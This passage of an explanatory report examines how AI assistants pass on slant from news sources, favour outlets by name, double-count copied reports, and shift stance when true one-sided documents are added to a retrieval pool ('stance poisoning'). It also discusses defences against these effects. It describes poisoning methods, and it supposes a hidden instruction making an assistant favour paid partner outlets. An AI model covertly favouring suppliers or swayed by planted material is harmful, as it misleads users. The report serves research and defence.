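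A fact counted as shared if more than one side stated it. For each remaining fact, an automatic detector estimated how many of five human annotators would consider it slanted. The resulting set had about 71,400 facts, of which 47,000 were shared, 19,200 were specific to one side but neutral, and 5,200 were specific to one side and slanted.

The models under test received the question and all three articles. Lai and colleagues scored their answers with three measures:

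Coverage = neutral facts from the articles that the answer includes ÷ all neutral facts from the articles

BiasRatio = slanted facts from the articles that the answer includes ÷ all facts in the answer

SBias for one side = that side's slanted facts that the answer includes ÷ all of that side's slanted facts

The neutral facts are the shared facts plus any neutral facts that only one side reports, with each fact counted once. Measuring coverage is necessary because an empty answer would contain no slant.

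Suppose, as an invented example, that a city council votes to build a tram line. Three articles about the vote contain ten neutral facts between them, such as the cost and the route, and five slanted facts, all of them true:

| Side | Slanted fact | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The line's main opponent owns a car dealership. | Yes |
| Left | One councillor who voted no has never taken a bus. | No |
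| Centre | The mayor announced her re-election campaign that day. | No |
| Right | The mayor lives two streets from a planned stop. | Yes |
| Right | Another city's tram line cost twice its budget. | Yes |

The model's answer contains eight facts, of which five are neutral and three slanted:

Coverage = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

BiasRatio = 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%

SBias = 1 ÷ 2 = 50% for the left, 0 ÷ 1 = 0% for the centre and 2 ÷ 2 = 100% for the right

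If the model added four general tram facts found in none of the articles, the BiasRatio would fall to 3 ÷ 12 = 25%, even though the answer would still contain all three slanted facts. SBias would not change. A low BiasRatio can therefore come from padding as well as from careful selection.

### How much slant the models passed on

The table shows the results for all 1,907 questions. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

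| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias left | SBias centre | SBias right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers covered the most neutral facts and also carried the most slant. Lai and colleagues leave it out of their rankings because it wrote the reference answers, so its own answers are more likely to match them. No other model had both the highest Coverage and the lowest BiasRatio.

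The answers as a whole were no more slanted than the articles, although the paper's subtitle refers to "selective amplification". The articles for an average question contain 2.7 slanted facts and, after removing repeats, about 21 neutral ones. Slanted facts therefore make up roughly 11% of the distinct facts in the sources, compared with 8 to 11% of the facts in the answers. The models reproduced slanted facts about as often as neutral ones, so they neither filtered out the slant nor concentrated it.

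Larger models did no better. On a subset of 500 questions, Lai and colleagues compared the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SBias was higher in the larger version, rising from 46% to 54% for the left, from 53% to 66% for the centre and from 56% to 62% for the right. The larger version's answers were a third longer but covered no more of the neutral facts. SBias also rose on every side between the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Each of these scores has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so only the increase for the centre in Qwen2.5 is clear on its own.

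The smaller Llama 3.1 reproduced the least slant of any model, 41 to 47% on each side, in answers averaging only 64 words.

Llama 2 and Qwen2 reproduced slightly less of each side's slant, by 1 to 6 points, when a passage from an ordinary web search came before the three articles.

### Whether right-leaning slant has an advantage

The four ranked models all reproduced more slanted facts from the right than from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for every model includes zero. For Llama 2, which had the largest gap, it runs from −1.3 to +7.5 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently favour slanted facts from the right, though they acknowledge that the intervals include zero and call the pattern a tendency.

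Agreement among four models is weak evidence. If there were no real difference, four independent models would all lean the same way by chance one time in eight, and these four were not independent because they were given the same articles. The articles also contain fewer than one slanted fact each on average, so a single fact can move a question's SBias from 0 to 100%.

Repeated runs and newer models weaken the claim further. Lai and colleagues reran the first 100 questions on three of the models. TxGemma favoured the right over the centre in every run, Qwen2 did so in one of three runs, and DeepSeek did so in neither of its two. Of the six newer models that answered 500 questions, four reproduced more of the centre's slant than the right's.

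The order of the articles might also matter. The models always received the left-leaning article first and the right-leaning one last, so a model that gave less weight to the middle of its prompt would neglect the centre even without a political bias. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In that study, 13 models summarised sets of left, centre and right articles in four different orders. The order made no significant difference, and centrist views were still under-represented. A disadvantage for the centre is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence of a general advantage for the right.

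A centre rating from AllSides means only that an outlet does not predictably lean left or right, according to *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019). Such an outlet may still leave out important perspectives, so even if centre outlets really were at a disadvantage, that would not mean that models neglect neutral reporting.

### Neutrality prompts and preference training

Lai and colleagues tested whether standard methods could reduce the slant. Two of them only change the prompt. One explains what left, centre and right reporting are and asks for balance, and the other is a brief instruction to be neutral. The researchers also trained models on pairs of answers in which one was less slanted than the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from these pairs directly. The results for Qwen2 7B on 500 questions were:

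| Method | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias left | SBias centre | SBias right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Definitions and request for balance | 44.8% | 7.1% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Brief neutrality instruction | 42.8% | 6.7% | 62.0% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 20.6% | 2.4% | 63.5% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

DPO cut the BiasRatio to a quarter, but Coverage also fell by more than half. The pattern was similar for Llama 2. On that model, the researchers also tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers. This lowered the BiasRatio from 7.9% to 6.4%, but SBias rose on all three sides. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods reduce slant mainly by making the models say less.

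Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation. Leaving out facts at random would remove some slanted ones and lower SBias, but SBias rose on every side after DPO. If DPO had removed only neutral facts, the BiasRatio would have risen, but it fell. The figures are easier to explain if the answers contained a lot of material that matched nothing in the articles, like the general facts about trams. Llama 2's results also suggest this. It had the lowest BiasRatio without any treatment, which the paper attributes to fewer facts, yet its answers averaged 125 words, the longest of the eight models with reported lengths.

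No method reliably removed slanted facts while keeping the neutral ones. The prompt with definitions did best, lowering Qwen2's SBias by 2 to 5 points on each side, but it also lowered Coverage by 9 points. Huang and colleagues also found that the effect of such prompts depends heavily on the model.

Commercial products seem to do somewhat better, at least on tone. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet to summarize 13,777 American news articles. The summary was less slanted than the article for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, so most slanted articles kept their slant. About 95% of neutral articles stayed neutral. The researchers scored the framing, tone and evaluative language of each text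 as a whole, and did not track which facts the summaries kept. A summary can drop an article's angry tone but keep its one-sided selection of facts, and the calmer wording may make that selection harder to notice.

### Limits of the evidence

The models in PoliFrameQA date from 2023 to 2025, and the largest open one has 72 billion weights, so the strongest assistants of late 2026 may select facts differently. The study covers only American political news in English, and each side supplies one short excerpt. A model working from full articles has to leave out a larger share of the facts, and nobody knows whether slanted facts would carry over into its answers as well as they did here.

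The labels are also uncertain. People who judged a sample of 594 facts agreed only moderately on which were slanted (a kappa score of 0.46, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The automatic detector matched their majority view about as well as they matched each other. With a cut-off of 0.25 instead of 0.30, it would have labelled another 1,731 facts as slanted, a third more.

Some of the "facts" are opinions. One article stated as fact that Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, undermined democracy, and all the annotators marked the statement as slanted. The petition detail in the Fox News report, by contrast, is a fact that an editor chose to include. PoliFrameQA counts both as informational bias, so its scores do not show how much of the slant came from selection alone.

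Slant can also come from the model itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six training datasets they examined, and the models' views on policy closely matched those in the data.

### What a supplier's selection of facts can do

An assistant that draws on articles from several political sides may still pass on the slant of each. Suppose a licensed newspaper mentions another city's cost overruns whenever it writes about trams. That detail could appear in many answers about tram lines, even if the assistant also draws on two competing newspapers. This could happen without the newspaper publishing anything false or its editors intending to influence anyone.

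The usual checks would not catch this. A fact-checker would confirm the overruns, and the citation would lead to an article that reports them. The influence ratio would not detect it either, because it counts links rather than the facts an answer takes from each source.

It would be more useful for the assistant to name the outlet that stressed a slanted fact and add what the others reported than to remove every such fact. A reader may have good reason to want to know that the line's main opponent sells cars. PoliFrameQA does not score attribution, so it can't show whether models answer this way.

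The study does not test unequal supply, such as a contract that gives an assistant one publisher's full articles but only its rivals' headlines, although *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) suggests that controlling the mix of documents may steer an answer's stance. The study's method could fill a gap in the German research on Axel Springer, which rated the political leaning of the cited outlets but not of the answers. Before the contract ends, researchers could list the slanted facts about a pension reform that appear in Welt and in no other major outlet. They could then count how many of these facts ChatGPT includes, and repeat the exercise with new articles if the feed stops. If, in a hypothetical case, ChatGPT used 12 of 20 such facts with the feed and 7 of 20 without it, Welt's SBias would fall from 60% to 35%. A gap of that size could be chance with so few facts, so the researchers would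 need several hundred. People would also have to check the labels.

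## How models weigh sources by name, and how they should

A language model may treat the same article differently depending on which outlet's name appears above it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, February 2026) tested twelve models and found that most preferred articles attributed to left-leaning and centrist outlets, whatever the articles said. This matters for paid feeds because an assistant that credits its suppliers has to keep their names attached to their text.

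### The experiment with hidden and swapped names

For each of 3,855 events, Khan and colleagues collected three articles from AllSides, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They told the models to act as an experienced news editor, choose the article that best met journalistic standards, and explain the choice. They varied the order of the articles so that no side benefited from its place in the list. The models came from six developers and included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1, but none of the strongest models of 2026.

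The researchers tested the models under six conditions. In the first, the models saw only titles and texts, and in the second they also saw the outlets' names. The third added an instruction to ignore preconceived notions about news sources. In the other three, the researchers swapped outlet names between two sides, so a Fox News article might be attributed to the New York Times.

Models already chose right-leaning articles less often when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names widened the gap. When the names were swapped, models selected right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The texts were the same in every condition, so the names must have changed the choices. The smallest models chose more evenly. Telling models to ignore preconceptions did little and sometimes strengthened the preference.

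In another test, the researchers wrote pairs of articles with the same content and attached names from a set of about 60 outlets. If names made no difference, every outlet would win half its comparisons. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so an outlet one standard deviation above the average won about 68% of the time. When the researchers asked the model to compare outlets without showing it any articles, the standard deviation was 29 points, about what a fixed ranking from best to worst would produce. Showing the model articles therefore weakened the effect of the names but didn't remove it.

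Names may matter less in ordinary answers than in this experiment. The experiment involved choosing an article for publication, whereas a model answering a question can draw on all three. The prompt also asked about journalistic standards, which encourages a model to consider reputation. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites earlier work in which models given conflicting web pages mostly followed the most relevant one and largely ignored its source. Names probably matter most in systems where a model decides which retrieved articles to keep, since that is nearly the same task as choosing one to publish.

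### What a name is worth to a supplier

Many licensing contracts require the assistant to credit the publisher. If the input to the model that ranks or summarises the articles includes that credit, a well-regarded publisher gets an advantage that its contract may not mention. A right-leaning publisher with the same contract might be better off if the input left out its name.

The form of a source's name also affects how much a model favors it. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the full name, but in only 53% when shown the account name @apfactcheck. A feed that labels every article with a familiar brand may therefore carry more weight with a model than the same text collected from social media. Impostors can exploit this too, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight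 a model gives a message even when nothing confirms the claim. A direct feed is safer against impostors because the operator knows who sent the text.

The preference that Khan and colleagues measured is learned in training and does not depend on a contract. Models with strong preferences ranked outlets in much the same order, even when they came from different developers. A respected newspaper can therefore benefit on assistants whose makers pay it nothing, and it keeps the benefit when a contract ends. This may be one reason OpenAI's partners also do well on other companies' tools. A contractual preference would be a rule that one company adds to its own product, such as a ranking bonus for partners, and the company could remove it quickly.

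A contract could also create a learned preference for the supplier if the company used the supplier's articles in post-training. Two models in the study started from the same version of Llama, but one was post-trained by Meta and the other by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The standard deviation of the outlets' win rates was 19 points in Meta's model and only 4 in DeepSeek's. Post-training can evidently change such preferences greatly, but the study did not test whether training on one publisher's articles makes a model favour that publisher.

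An AI company could easily make its assistant favour outlets the company has contracts with. In a shopping test, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Models seem to follow instructions to favour something much better than instructions to disregard something. A line naming preferred outlets in the assistant's instructions would probably work, and users would not see it.

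An AI company could hide outlets' names from its ranking system and its model, and add the citations afterwards. This would remove any learned preference for a name but leave any ranking bonus tied to the feed, so the company could tell the two apart.

### Six ways to weight sources

Every search system weights sources somehow, even if nobody wrote a rule about particular outlets. The main methods reward different things:

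| Method | What it rewards | Who sets it | How a paid feed could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rank | Text that closely matches the question | The engineers who build and train the ranking system | Full articles contain more passages that can match than headlines do |
| Reliability ratings | A high score for accuracy and openness | A rating firm, and the operator that chooses the firm | Large publishers are more likely to have a rating |
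| Preferred domains | Being on the list | The operator, a software developer or the user | The contract could put the supplier on the list |
| Link popularity | Links from sites that themselves have many links | Everyone who publishes links | Citations bring readers, some of whom link to the articles |
| Quotas | Belonging to a category with few members | The operator, which defines the categories | The only licensed paper in a category may fill its places |
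| Judgement by the model | A good reputation in the training data, and convincing text | Nobody directly, though the developer influences it through training | The feed supplies clean text under a recognised name |

A false article can be perfectly relevant, even though relevance sounds the most neutral of these. Link popularity, the basis of Google's original search engine, is hard for one company to control, but it favours old and famous sites. A quota can either favour a feed or restrict it. A limit of two passages per publisher would stop one supplier from filling the prompt, and a quota can also reserve places for each stance.

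Most systems probably combine several methods, so a small bonus for partners can matter a lot. Suppose a system multiplies relevance by reliability. A partner's article scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720, and a competitor's scores 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.738. A 5% bonus lifts the partner's score to 0.756. If the prompt has room for only one of the two articles, the bonus causes the system to include the partner's instead of the competitor's.

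AI companies disclose some of their rules. Google, for example, discloses limits on user posts in AI Overviews, but OpenAI's help page does not list ChatGPT's ranking factors. Google also publishes the guidelines its human raters use to judge search results, which stress expertise and trustworthiness, but says the ratings do not directly set a site's rank. OpenAI and Anthropic let software developers restrict a model's web search to chosen domains. A publisher can't learn from these disclosures how much weight its articles get compared with a competitor's, or whether a licence changes that.

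### Ten reports from one feed

Any of these methods can go wrong if a system counts the same evidence several times. Suppose an assistant retrieves ten articles from one feed, all reporting that a car factory will close. Before reading them, it has no reason to think the claim more likely true than false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio for every independent report:

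ten independent reports: 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

ten copies of one report: 3 to 1

Most sets of articles lie between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reports, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. The average of n independent and equally accurate reports has an error variance 1/n as large as that of a single report. If the reports are equally correlated, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n as large. The number of independent reports that would be equally informative is therefore:

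effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to the decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that it is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large and equally correlated. For ten reports with a correlation of 0.9:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10 ÷ 9.1 ≈ 1.1

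Raising the likelihood ratio of 3 to the power of the effective number gives approximate odds that the factory will close:

| Correlation between reports | Effective number out of ten | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 324 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 3.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the effective number of reports nearly in half. However many articles the feed delivers, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.11 for a correlation of 0.9. Another thousand articles would add almost nothing, while one report from an unrelated source would triple the odds, from 3.3 to 1 to about 10 to 1. To confirm a claim, an assistant should look for a report with a different origin instead of more articles from the same feed.

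The formula slightly overestimates the effective number of reports when they only state whether something is true. For three such reports, each 65% reliable and with a correlation of 0.3, Shao and colleagues calculate an effective number of 1.70, while the formula gives 1.88.

The correlation within a real news feed probably depends on the claim. Ten AP articles that quote the same vote count have a correlation close to 1. If ten reporters at one newspaper each interview different factory workers, their evidence is largely separate, so the correlation may be much lower. But the reporters share editors, who influence which facts the articles stress. One feed may therefore deserve several votes on what happened at the factory, but little more than one on how to frame it.

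### Followers, rumours and copied exam answers

Philosophers have debated the same problem for human experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

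Goldman doubts that agreement always adds weight. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when more people repeat it uncritically. In terms of the factory example, if someone would repeat a report whether it was true or false, their repeating it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

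Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions never add support and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey argued for a similar view in 2013, and *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, illustrates her reasoning with an exam. A student who wants to cheat sees that Anna has one answer to a logic problem and that Beth and Chad have the opposite one, and has also seen Chad copy from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer first, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement adds some support. If he copied blindly, it adds none, but Lackey thinks this is because he formed his belief irrationally, and she sees no need for a general rule about dependence.

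Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. One woman tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If she judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, their number hardly matters, because they all used the same method and were bound to agree. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known.

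A useful test for a news report is whether someone who had read its source could have predicted what it would say. A website that automatically republishes every AP story adds nothing to the AP's report, but an editor who phones a second source before running a story, and sometimes decides against it, does add something. Ten reporters who each rewrite the same police statement fail the test even though none of them copied another's article, because anyone who had read the statement could have predicted what they would write.

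### What models do with copies

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Of the 123 genuine cases of copying in a labelled sample, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner and 22 were other licensed material. Much of this duplication is therefore a normal result of selling news, and a paid feed can easily contain it.

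The researchers then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

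The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and none after three copies with the note, even though three copies provide the same evidence as one. The note seems to have led it to discount the report altogether.

When Reuters, the AP and the BBC replaced the invented outlets, Phi-4 accepted 55% of the claims instead of 90%. This may be because three world-famous newsrooms would be unlikely to report on somebody who didn't appear in its training data.

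Repetition can also outweigh a preference for authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory tables of facts from invented sources. Most models favored tables from governments, followed by those from newspapers, then those from private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favored it over the government's. The repetition shifted the models' choices by 30 percentage points on average. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two users, the shift was only 6 points, even though two people now agreed. The models evidently responded to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

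The strongest recent models do much better if they know how the reports are related. When Shao and colleagues gave models the exact correlation between reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three complete copies as 2.9 reports rather than one. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku with copies, but it made all three models less accurate when the reports were independent. A blanket rule against counting a supplier twice can therefore make models ignore good evidence.

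In practice, an assistant rarely knows how correlated its sources' reports are. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell copying from independent confirmation, since two honest witnesses may write nearly the same thing. He also had AI agents write between 1 and 32 reports on a single piece of evidence, and combined the reports as if they were independent. The resulting range of estimates contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow.

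Removing copies before giving articles to the model works well when the copies are easy to recognise. Metales and colleagues tested this with 15,084 real articles and inserted claims. Showing Phi-4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of copied false claims from about 60% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. But their text-matching tool recognised none of 200 articles that an AI model had reworded. A second tool, which compares the names in two articles, caught most AI rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a common source.

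A paid feed could mark each article as original reporting, agency copy or a rewritten press release. This would give the model information it lacks and improve how it weighs sources. But the supplier has a reason to be vague about where an article came from, because one marked as a reprint would count for less.

### Whether weighting by reliability is partisan

Weighting sources by reliability raises a political objection. Conservative critics in the United States accuse rating firms such as NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site. If the critics are right, an assistant that uses these ratings favours one side of politics while appearing to favour only accuracy.

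Yang's data on AI search are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. He used quality scores that combine several sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's. Between 90% and 96% of the rated news citations from each company's models went to high-quality outlets. OpenAI's models had the highest share of citations to high-quality outlets and also cited the fewest right-leaning outlets. This pattern would appear if the ratings were biased against the right, but also if the right-leaning outlets in the data made more errors.

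Goldman argues that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. Ratings can go wrong in a similar way, because a rater might give a higher score to an outlet whose view of the world seems sensible to them. Track records are better evidence because they depend less on the rater's outlook. To measure them, fact-checkers with different politics could examine claims from many outlets without seeing the outlets' names. The ratings would be biased if left- and right-leaning outlets with the same error rate had different ratings. If the error rates differed as much as the ratings did, weighting outlets by rating would be justified even though it favoured one side.

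Dropping the ratings would not make an assistant neutral either. The models that Khan and colleagues tested had no ratings in their prompts and still preferred the names of left-leaning and centrist sources. A publisher can at least challenge whoever wrote an explicit rating.

Treating all sources equally has its own bias, because it rewards volume. Suppose a search about rent control finds 40 articles. Thirty newspapers owned by one company have reprinted the same article against it, and ten other papers have each published their own reporting. The company's share of the weight depends on what counts as equal:

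equal weight per article or per newspaper: 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

equal weight per original report: 1 ÷ 11 ≈ 9%

The first rule gives three-quarters of the influence to whoever owns the most newspapers. It would also favour a supplier whose feed delivers thousands of articles a day. Counting original reports solves this problem without anyone judging a newspaper's politics, so it should come before any rating. But a story that one person invented would count as much as a careful reporter's, so an assistant still needs some measure of reliability.

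That measure should depend on the subject. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture institutions, and individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than officials. A regional newspaper may deserve more weight than a national one on its town council and less on monetary policy. Missing ratings also need care, because about 28% of the news sites in Yang's data had no quality score. An assistant that treated them all as unreliable would favour established publishers, which are also the most likely to have a licence.

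Goldman's list also includes interests and biases, which apply to whoever sets the weights. An AI company that has paid for a feed wants it to be useful, so it is poorly placed to judge the supplier's reliability. An outside rater would be more credible if neither the supplier nor the AI company could influence its scores.

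## One-sided but true supply compared with data poisoning

In an experiment published in October 2026, researchers changed AI models' answers to disputed questions by adding true documents that argued for only one side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* calls this stance poisoning. In data poisoning, someone places material in a system's training data or retrieval pool to make the system behave as they want. A paid feed could have the same effect without anyone planning it, since a newspaper with a firm editorial line also supplies true articles that mostly favour one side. The main differences between such a feed and data poisoning are whether the AI company agreed to receive the material and why the supplier sent it.

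### Adding true documents from one side

The experiment covered 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. The retrieval pool held more than 50,000 documents, including arguments on each topic from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. The researchers had an AI model write up to seven more documents per topic, based on real source passages. These additions all supported the proposal in one version of the pool and all opposed it in another. Two people checked 252 of the 588 additions and concluded that the sources backed every verifiable claim and that every document was clearly one-sided.

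On average, the seven documents added to a topic made up 18.9% of its debate documents, but all the added documents together were less than 1% of the pool. The share within the topic matters more, because a search about birth control rarely returns documents about anything else.

Another model then judged whether each answer supported the proposal (+1), was neutral (0) or opposed it (−1). The stance score is the average:

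stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all scored answers

If five of ten answers support the proposals, three are neutral and two oppose them, the score is (5 − 2) ÷ 10 = +0.3. Refusals and blocked answers do not count. With 18.9% of the debate documents coming from one side's additions, the four models scored as follows:

| Model | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
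|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 |

All four moved towards the side with the extra documents, though Gemma's score of −0.095 is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers tested a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.8, with smaller additions too:

| Additions as a share of the topic's debate documents | Supporting | Opposing |
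|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Claude scored +0.043 with no additions, so the largest additions moved it by about 0.33 in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

The search gave the model five documents per question. When the additions supported the proposal, they made up an average of 1.7 of the five, or 35%. The prompt also instructed the model to use only those documents, and not to refuse or call them insufficient. A commercial assistant can search again and draw on what it learned in training, so the same additions would probably influence its answers less.

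A newspaper might publish seven columns on rent control in a few months. Whether they would reach the 18.9% share depends on what else the assistant can find. A regional publisher could easily exceed that share in a dispute over a local tax, but no single publisher is likely to reach it on American abortion law.

### Why fact-checks and filters miss it

A fact-checker would approve all of these documents, as well as most of the slanted facts in PoliFrameQA. Tests of whether an answer is faithful to its sources don't detect the slant either, because an answer that accurately summarises five one-sided documents gets a high mark.

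Some defences against poisoning look for documents that don't fit with the rest. TrustRAG groups documents by meaning and discards those that stand apart, while GRADA favours documents that resemble many others. *Factual Yet One-Sided* argues that such filters may miss one-sided material, although it did not test them. An article against rent control uses much the same vocabulary as a balanced one, so it doesn't stand out. If most of the retrieved articles oppose rent control, a lone article in favour might look like the outlier. Removing copies would not have worked in that study, because no two of the added documents were near-duplicates.

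The researchers tested a common method that picks documents unlike those already chosen. When the additions opposed the proposals, slightly fewer of them reached the prompt with this method than when documents were chosen by stance (0.90 against 0.99 out of five). Yet the stance score was −0.148 with this method and +0.038 with selection by stance. Documents can differ in wording and argument and still take the same side. An auditor who only counts how many of a supplier's articles reach the prompt could therefore misjudge the answer's stance.

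### Two for, two against and one neutral

The paper's own defence filters the search results before they reach the model. A small classifier labels the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then passes on the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one, looking as far down as rank 50 if it can't find enough. It also adds a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. Labelling 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the typical time to write an answer.

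This defence does not depend on knowing who supplied a document or why, so it could work equally well against planted documents and against a paid feed that happens to lean one way.

On Claude Opus 4.8, the defence brought the stance score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350, depending on the size and direction of the additions. The improvements at the smallest share could be chance. Most of the improvement came from using the quota to choose documents, as an instruction can't provide arguments that are missing from the prompt. With the largest set of supporting additions, the score fell from +0.373 to +0.256 with the instruction alone, to +0.153 with the quota alone and to +0.024 with both.

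The other four models still scored between +0.045 and +0.063 after the defence with supporting additions. For three of them, this remaining shift is probably not due to chance. But it may have little to do with the additions, since Claude leaned the same way by a similar amount without them. No clear shift remained with opposing additions.

A model that argued firmly for half of the proposals and firmly against the other half would score zero, so a score of zero does not mean that each answer was balanced. The ratings of individual answers are more reassuring. On the pool without additions, the defence raised the average mark for covering the relevant arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and marks for accuracy hardly changed.

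The defence can also fail when its classifier mislabels documents. For a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two documents as opposing the machines because they strongly criticised something, but they were criticising online voting in order to defend the machines. As a result, four of the five documents in the prompt supported the machines, and the number of additions among them rose from three to four.

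The quota also applies regardless of who wrote the documents. A single licensed newspaper could supply both supporting articles and both opposing ones, and would then decide which arguments represent each side. If it regularly quoted the weakest opponents of a policy, the assistant's answer would look balanced but still favour the policy. An assistant using such a quota would also need a limit per supplier.

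### False balance on settled questions

The experiment included only questions without a widely accepted answer. The same quota could mislead people on a settled question. In a hypothetical search about whether the measles vaccine causes autism, 46 of the 50 documents returned explain that it does not, two are neutral, and two claim that it does.

share of the false claim in the search results: 2 ÷ 50 = 4%

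share of the false claim in the prompt: 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

The quota increases the false claim's prominence tenfold, even if the two documents supporting it ranked 49th and 50th. Under the added instruction, the model should balance its answer only "if the question is genuinely contested". A strong model might therefore still answer correctly, but it would have to reject two of its five documents.

Applying the quota only to disputed questions would be an improvement, but someone then has to decide which questions are disputed, and a supplier gains if it can make a settled question look disputed. Tobacco companies did this for decades by paying for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

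Many questions also combine settled and disputed parts. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel warms the climate, but people reasonably disagree about whether a carbon tax is the best response. An assistant asked about the tax should present both sides of the policy argument without treating the warming as disputed. A rule that counts whole documents can't separate the two parts, because one article may contain both a good argument against the tax and a false claim about warming.

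### False answers and planted triggers

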